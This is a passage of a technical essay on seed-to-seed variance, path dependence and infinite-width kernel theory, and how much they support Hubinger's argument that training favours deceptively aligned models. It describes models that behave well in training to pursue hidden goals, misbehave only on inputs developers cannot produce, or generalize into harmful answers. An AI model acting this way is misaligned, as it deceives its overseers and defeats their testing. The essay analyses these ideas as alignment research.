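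All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and in the random batches. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the runs that used syntax and those that mostly compared words lay in separate low-loss regions of weight space. This split suggests that a single linear approximation would not describe these models well. They were trained on a full data set, whereas fine-tuning on a handful of examples can be fairly close to lazy training.

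Some differences between test scores are only noise from the finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small task. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar sentences was only 0.21 points. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of its variation came from real differences between the trained models. A range from 0% to 66% is far too wide to be test-set noise.

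Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied how such splits arise by training small transformers to turn statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front works for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" requires moving the main verb's auxiliary. The training questions fitted both rules, and networks from all 50 seeds reached 100% accuracy on test sentences of the same kind.

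On sentences where the rules gave different answers, the runs that had stabilized ended at either 0% or 100%. The other runs oscillated between the rules during training, so their behaviour also depended on when training stopped.

The training data affected how many seeds learned the correct rule. Besides the questions, the models were trained to copy statements. If none of these statements had a clause embedded in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" above, no seed learned the correct rule. If all of them did, most seeds learned it. With a mixture, the outcome depended on the seed. So a developer who changed the mixture slightly might see no difference in test scores but a large change in the share of runs that follow each rule.

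Li and colleagues' parentheses classifiers also fell into distinct groups. With two or three layers, a network could learn either the counting rule or the nesting rule, depending on its settings and seed. Weight decay favoured nesting in two-layer networks but counting in one- and three-layer ones, so stronger regularization did not always select the same "simplest" rule.

The one-layer networks that fell back on the first symbol when the other rules disagreed are particularly relevant to path dependence. They can't have relied on this shortcut for ordinary strings, because it would have failed on half of the negative training examples. Some networks that ended up counting had gone through a similar phase earlier. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the network learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. If so, something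 the network learned early could persist without visibly affecting its ordinary test score.

Larger models may vary less from seed to seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs could add the longer numbers while the others mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with width or depth, but one-layer networks never succeeded at any width.

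Zhao and colleagues then re-randomized the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model, and trained 80 copies on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. With half a billion parameters, some copies learned to give a valid answer and others scored close to zero. With 1.5 billion parameters, all 80 learned to give one. The smaller model's runs also stopped splitting into these two groups when questions made up more than 20% of the data. The experiment tested whether models learn a format that appears in the training data, and the copies started with mostly the same weights, so it is weaker evidence of how fully independent runs would behave on unfamiliar inputs.

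### Why average loss can't settle the question

A model's loss is an average over many predictions, most of which don't depend on which rule it has learned. Suppose the rule matters for one word in 10,000, and that a model with the right rule gives the correct word a probability of 90% while a model with the wrong rule gives it 1%. On that word, the second model's loss is higher by ln 90, or about 4.5. Averaged over all the words, the difference is 0.00045. The losses of the five successful runs in *Through the Looking Glass* differed by up to 0.036, about 80 times as much, so nobody could detect the wrong rule by comparing losses like these. If the rules never disagree on the test data, as with the questions and the parentheses, the loss contains no information about which rule the model learned.

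Comparing individual predictions is a better test, but it has the same weakness if the inputs come from the usual distribution. Choosing the best of several runs may not help much either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that a small change to an image won't alter a classifier's answer. For handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set generally did well on another, but for pictures of frost on Mars, the correlation between seeds' scores on the two test sets was only 31%.

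Off-distribution behaviour doesn't always vary so much. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studied models that give harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on bad advice about just one. As a 32-billion-parameter model's training loss on risky financial advice fell, its answers to unrelated questions generally became more harmful. Changing the learning schedule made little difference, and the remaining gaps between runs shrank as the researchers sampled more answers. All the runs started from the same pretrained model, which may already have favoured one way of generalizing strongly enough to outweigh such changes.

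In principle, seeds in the feature-learning limit also agree on unfamiliar inputs. The splits between seeds must therefore come from something the limit leaves out, such as limited width, very long training, or a near-tie between two rules like the one in the wide coin agent. More width would reduce the splits in the first case but not necessarily in the others. Wider networks succeeded more often in the addition experiment, which is encouraging, but the task may simply be easier for them. A more direct test would be to train μP networks of increasing width on the ambiguous grammar data and count how many seeds learn each rule.

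## What the limits can support in arguments about which goals training selects

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that if path dependence is low, one can predict what kind of model training will produce just by comparing the candidate models. Infinite-width theory gives this argument only limited support, even though it provides a formula for what a lazy network learns.

### Hubinger's argument for the case of low path dependence

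A deceptively aligned model has its own goal and behaves well in training only so that it can pursue that goal later. Hubinger compares it with two kinds of aligned model. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in, while a corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to that goal, so it works out what its developers want and does it. Hubinger assumes training so varied and demanding that every successful model fully understands the intended goal. All three kinds then behave alike in training, so only the inductive bias can determine which one training selects.

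If path dependence is high, one has to ask which changes training would make first. If it is low, Hubinger compares static properties of the finished models, mainly simplicity and speed. Simplicity here means how little information it takes to specify the model's algorithm in its weights. One version of the argument counts models. Only one goal exactly matches the intended one, a few pointers lead to it, and a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal.

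Another version splits a model into a world model, a search procedure and a goal. Every successful model needs roughly the same world model and search procedure, so models differ in complexity mainly because of their goals. An internally aligned model has to specify the whole intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned one has to specify a pointer to it. A deceptive model needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, so it doesn't get more complex even if the intended goal does.

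Speed favours the aligned models, because a deceptive model must also work out that good behaviour serves its goal. Hubinger expects this to matter less, since developers build larger models so that they can compute more, and the smallest networks that fit their data tend to generalize badly. Hubinger concludes that training favours deception by default, but leaves open by how much. Each extra bit of simplicity doubles the odds, so a 10-bit gap means odds of about 1,000 to 1. Hubinger thinks a modest intervention might overcome that, whereas a gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

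A reader of the talk objected that a deceptive model also needs a full description of the training objective in its world model, and a pointer to it. An aligned model could use the same pointer as its goal, with little added complexity. Corrigibly aligned models already work this way, so the disagreement is about how many bits a reliable pointer takes compared with a long-term goal.

Hubinger cites two pieces of evidence for low path dependence. The first is that networks that grok arithmetic eventually reach exactly the right algorithm, whatever they were doing before. A questioner pointed out that this depended on weight decay, and Hubinger agreed. Since weight decay can erase the influence of early training, grokking is better evidence about some training recipes than about neural networks in general. The second is a line of research on random networks that includes *Is SGD a Bayesian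 sampler?* by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020). Hubinger leans only slightly towards low path dependence, and says that mixtures of high and low path dependence are possible.

Hubinger doesn't appeal to lazy training or the neural tangent kernel. Grokking would be a strange argument for a lazy model because, according to Kumar and colleagues, a network groks by leaving the lazy regime.

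### What the kernel limits would add

Someone who wanted to base the low path-dependence argument on infinite-width theory could put it like this:

1. In the limit, a prior over functions and the training data together determine what a network learns.
2. Real networks are close enough to the limit.
3. One can read the prior in terms of goals, and so find out whether it favours deceptive models.

The argument needs all three premises, and each of them has problems.

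### Training as sampling from a prior

Before training, an infinitely wide network with random weights computes a random function called a Gaussian process, whose distribution can serve as a prior. If we repeatedly draw random weights and keep only the networks that fit the training data, the functions they compute follow the Bayesian posterior, which is the prior restricted to functions that fit. The outcome doesn't depend on a training path, because this procedure samples networks without training them.

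Lazy training gives similar but not identical results to drawing random networks and keeping those that fit the label. In the earlier example with two inputs 60 degrees apart, about 28% of lazily trained networks had a negative output at the second input, compared with 22% of the random networks kept.

Mingard and colleagues tested how well the Bayesian posterior predicts ordinary training. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They ran the training a million times from different random weights, stopping each run as soon as the network fitted all the training images, and recorded how it labelled 100 test images. They treated each pattern of 100 labels as a function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. Sampling random weights until some fit 10,000 images would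 take far too long, so they drew the posterior samples from the corresponding Gaussian process.

The two sets of probabilities agreed well. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and for most of these, the two probabilities differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the posterior samples. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the inductive bias is present before training, and that the optimizer makes only a second-order difference.

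This is evidence that the outcome is predictable, but not that every run has the same outcome. The trained networks mislabelled about two test images each on average, and they did not all mislabel the same ones. If the prior gave equal weight to two goals, a perfect Bayesian sampler would choose between them at random, much like the two-weight coin agent. For training to always find the same simplest solution, one function, or one family of similar functions, must also dominate the posterior.

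The results also do not favour the lazy limit in particular. On the same task, Mingard and colleagues also drew ten million samples from the infinite-width NTK model. The functions in these samples accounted for 65.8% of the trained networks, compared with 97.7% for the Gaussian process. They did not know why, but suggested that the NTK's infinitely small learning rate might be responsible.

The agreement also depends on the data. When the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels and used 50 test images, the functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the trained networks. They suggest that prior probabilities usually differ by so many orders of magnitude that they outweigh everything else that affects training, but that wrong labels shrink these differences and so give the optimizer more influence. A factor of ten is a little over three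 bits, so even the discrepancies in the main experiment could cancel a small gap between deceptive and aligned models, though they would hardly affect a gap of 10,000 bits.

The most serious limitation for the argument about deception is how the experiment defines a function. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to all 100 test images, which resembled the training images. Hubinger assumes that deceptive and aligned models behave alike on such inputs, so this kind of comparison would put them in the same category, however differently they behaved elsewhere.

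### Simple functions and large volumes

To get from a prior to a preference for simple goals, one has to know how simplicity relates to volume, the share of random weight settings that compute a given function. There are two claims here that are easy to confuse:

- Every function with a large volume is simple.
- Every simple function has a large volume.

The theory supports the first claim. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applied to neural networks a bound of the form

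P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, K(f) estimates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. The bound sets a ceiling on the probability of each function, and the ceiling is lower for complicated functions.

But the bound sets no minimum probability for simple outputs. In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019) explain that a universal computer fed random programs is likely to produce every simple output, whereas less powerful systems rarely produce some of them. In a model of how RNA molecules fold, for example, they found two equally simple shapes, one of which was 560 times as likely as the other, a difference of about nine bits. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) describes having many simple but improbable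 outputs as a signature of systems that obey the bound.

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* gives the example of the parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones in its input is odd. This function has a very short definition but is hard for neural networks to learn.

Dingle and colleagues prove that the outputs whose probability is at least Δ bits below its upper bound have a total probability of at most 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor, so a random draw rarely lands on one of them. This doesn't establish the probability of any particular simple function. A deceptive model might be simpler than an aligned one, yet random weights might rarely compute it. Counting goals has a similar gap, because many models with tiny volumes can still have a small total volume.

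The kind of simplicity the prior favours also matters. Mingard and colleagues found that more probable functions were simpler in the sense that fewer test images lay close to a boundary between the two classes. This measure is very different from the number of bits needed to specify a goal. In a comment on LawrenceC's 2026 forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, one reader doubted that the Gaussian-process prior favours simple functions in general, and argued that the right measure is the size of the circuit that computes a function, not the length of its description. If so, the extra reasoning a deceptive model has to do might make it less simple as well as slower, unless that reasoning can reuse circuits the model needs anyway.

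### Whether a frozen kernel can pass on what it learned

One could argue that the kernel limit gets the important things right even for networks that aren't lazy. Participants in a 2021 online debate tested this argument by asking whether a network with a frozen kernel can do transfer learning.

A sceptic of the kernel picture argued that a network can't learn new features in the infinite-width limit, because its hidden units compute the same functions after training as before. A car detector, for example, would have to be there by chance from the start. A defender replied that hidden units should be able to change for the same reasons the output does, and that an argument about a single training step wouldn't cover a full run. After reading the original proof by Jacot and colleagues, the defender accepted that individual units don't change in the limit.

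The defender still doubted that this ruled out learned features, since a feature might be a combination of many units. The sceptic conceded that some combinations change noticeably, but expected almost all to stay the same. The defender pointed out that a fixed kernel doesn't rule out transfer, because earlier training still changes the function from which later training starts. The sceptic then withdrew the claim that transfer was impossible, and argued instead that a frozen kernel allows only the weakest kind. This kind of transfer helps if features relate to the output in the same way in both tasks, and can hurt if the relation changes.

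The formula for the trained function confirms this. Suppose a lazy network has already been trained to output 1 at two inputs 60 degrees apart, and a new task labels only the first. The table compares this network with a fresh one whose initial output is zero.

| New task | Right answer at the second input | Fresh network | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same labels as before | 1 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
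| Labels reversed | −1 | −0.47 | 0.06 |

Pretraining helps in the first case but gives the wrong sign in the second, even though the new task depends on exactly the same features as the old one. A network that had learned useful features could reuse them in both cases.

The two never agreed on how much the kernel picture explains. The defender thought it captured everything important about performance on a single task, and found it implausible that transfer would work by a completely different mechanism. The sceptic replied that the evidence came from easy tasks. In later experiments by Vyas and colleagues, the network's advantage over its kernels grew with the amount of data, which favours the sceptic on this point.

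The defender's point about starting functions still matters for path dependence. If a lazy network carries over anything from an earlier task, its final function depends on its history, so the kernel picture can't both explain transfer and make the path irrelevant.

The earlier remark that the kernel model "simplifies away any path dependence", made by a coauthor of *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, describes an idealization. A model that leaves out an effect by construction can't be evidence that real networks lack that effect.

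The same author had a better argument for thinking in terms of priors. A Bayesian learner only reweights hypotheses and never learns features, but it could still generalize exactly as a neural network does. Feature learning might then be an efficient way to approximate some fixed prior. This is possible, but the prior would not be the kernel's, and nobody has a formula for it. The argument also requires that the order of the data not affect the distribution of outcomes, and whether it does is in dispute.

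### Reading goals from a kernel

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* concludes that its account of the prior means "not too much" for alignment. The kernel favours some patterns of output over others. One can calculate these patterns, called eigenfunctions, and for inputs spread evenly along a line, most of them were sine waves. The authors saw no way to express an idea such as "this network is deceptive" as a combination of sine waves.

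A reader replied that the sine waves probably came from the symmetry of the example, because shifting evenly spaced inputs leaves the kernel unchanged. More realistic data may well give different eigenfunctions. But they would still depend only on the architecture and inputs, not the labels, so there is no particular reason to expect them to correspond to goals.

The kernel is more useful for comparing specific behaviours. One can choose some test inputs, write down the outputs each behaviour would give, and calculate which set of outputs is more probable given the training data. An example from the explainer is whether a network will treat a lion in the snow more like a husky in the snow or a lion in the grass.

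Even this proved difficult in practice when one author trained a three-layer network on five points and compared it with the prior's predictions. The prior's predictions had a spike near 3 at one test input, which the network's outputs lacked, and were off in the wrong direction at another. The author suspected a misunderstanding of the theory or a mistake in the code. That seems likely, since the average prediction under this prior is ordinary kernel regression, which a wide enough network should match apart from its initial function. The network may also have been too far from the limit.

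To predict deceptive behavior, a kernel calculation would need the same inputs as a direct test, and possibly nobody can write them down. In the discussion of Hubinger's talk, a reader asked why one couldn't test a model on inputs unlike its training data. The reply was that a model might misbehave only in situations it can recognize but its developers can't produce, just as checking a solution can be easier than finding one.

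The premise that real networks are lazy is also in tension with the premise that their prior is about goals. Hubinger assumes that the models he compares have a world model, a search procedure and a goal. In a lazy network, the hidden layers stay too close to their random initial state for training to build these parts there. A wide enough lazy network might still imitate the behaviour of a model that has them, but adding up the complexity of the parts would not give the probability that the kernel assigns to that behaviour. Nearly lazy fine-tuning may be an exception, because pretraining may already have built the parts, but the prior then depends on pretraining.

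### Agreement between seeds without a closed-form prior

Infinitely wide networks that learn features avoid this tension, because training can build new structure in their hidden layers. Every seed also gives the same function in the limit. But the dichotomy theorem rules out a fixed kernel for these networks, and there is no known formula for comparing finished models by their prior probability without running the training.

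Theorists have derived approximate formulas for finite networks by adding corrections of order 1/width to the lazy solution. The formulas allow for some feature learning but are reliable only when the network stays fairly close to the lazy regime.

A different prior might eventually help. The reader who criticized the Gaussian-process prior in a comment on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* hoped to prove that Bayesian learning generalizes well for certain priors with smaller initial weights, but had not finished the proof and warned that it might not work. Even a successful proof would apply only to Bayesian sampling, and gradient descent might behave differently. Another reader expected posterior probabilities to explain much of what gradient descent does, but agreed that most of the work needed to show this remains to be done.

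Hubinger mentioned a mixed case that resembles the feature-learning limit, in which similar runs end in the same place and one can also predict the result from what happens early in training. Here, Hubinger's analysis of *high* path dependence seems more useful than the comparison of finished models. One question in that analysis is whether training perfects a model's rough early goals before the model understands that it is being trained. In the feature-learning limit, the order of these events would be the same for every seed, but one would still have to follow a run to learn the order.

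If wide networks trained from different seeds agreed, a single run would be more informative, since other networks with the same recipe and data should turn out much the same unless two goals are nearly tied. If one network became deceptive, the others would also. Hubinger suggests that ensembling might be enough to overcome a small bias towards deception. But an ensemble whose members differed only in their seeds would help little, so developers would have to vary the data or the recipe.

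### Doubts about the use of mean-field theory for safety

In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC was sceptical of Simon and colleagues' case for a scientific theory of deep learning, and wrote that all but three or four groups in independent AI safety research had given up on such a theory. LawrenceC took back part of this criticism a few days later in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*.

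LawrenceC's reassessment concerned mean-field theory and Tensor Programs, the framework behind Yang and Hu's results. LawrenceC now saw these as a research tradition that had made cumulative progress and whose predictions held up in practice. The main practical success is μP, which lets engineers tune the learning rate and other settings on a narrow network and reuse them on a wide one. The reassessment didn't extend to the lazy limit, which LawrenceC called beautiful but not how neural networks learn. LawrenceC also still thought that a theory of which features networks learn was far from established.

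One reader of the post found μP interesting but doubted that it could lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, because it only solves for settings that keep activations at a stable size. LawrenceC agreed that μP by itself isn't relevant to safety, though it might discourage people from using the NTK as their simplified model of a network. In the argument, μP served as a counterexample to the claim that theory never achieves anything.

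The reader's doubt seems fair for μP, but mean-field theory covers more than stable activations, since its equations describe how features change during training. However, these equations take the data distribution as given and apply to both meaningful text and random noise, so they can't explain on their own why some text would lead a model to acquire a particular goal. That would also require a good description of the structure in the text. The equations might then show how a network learns that structure.
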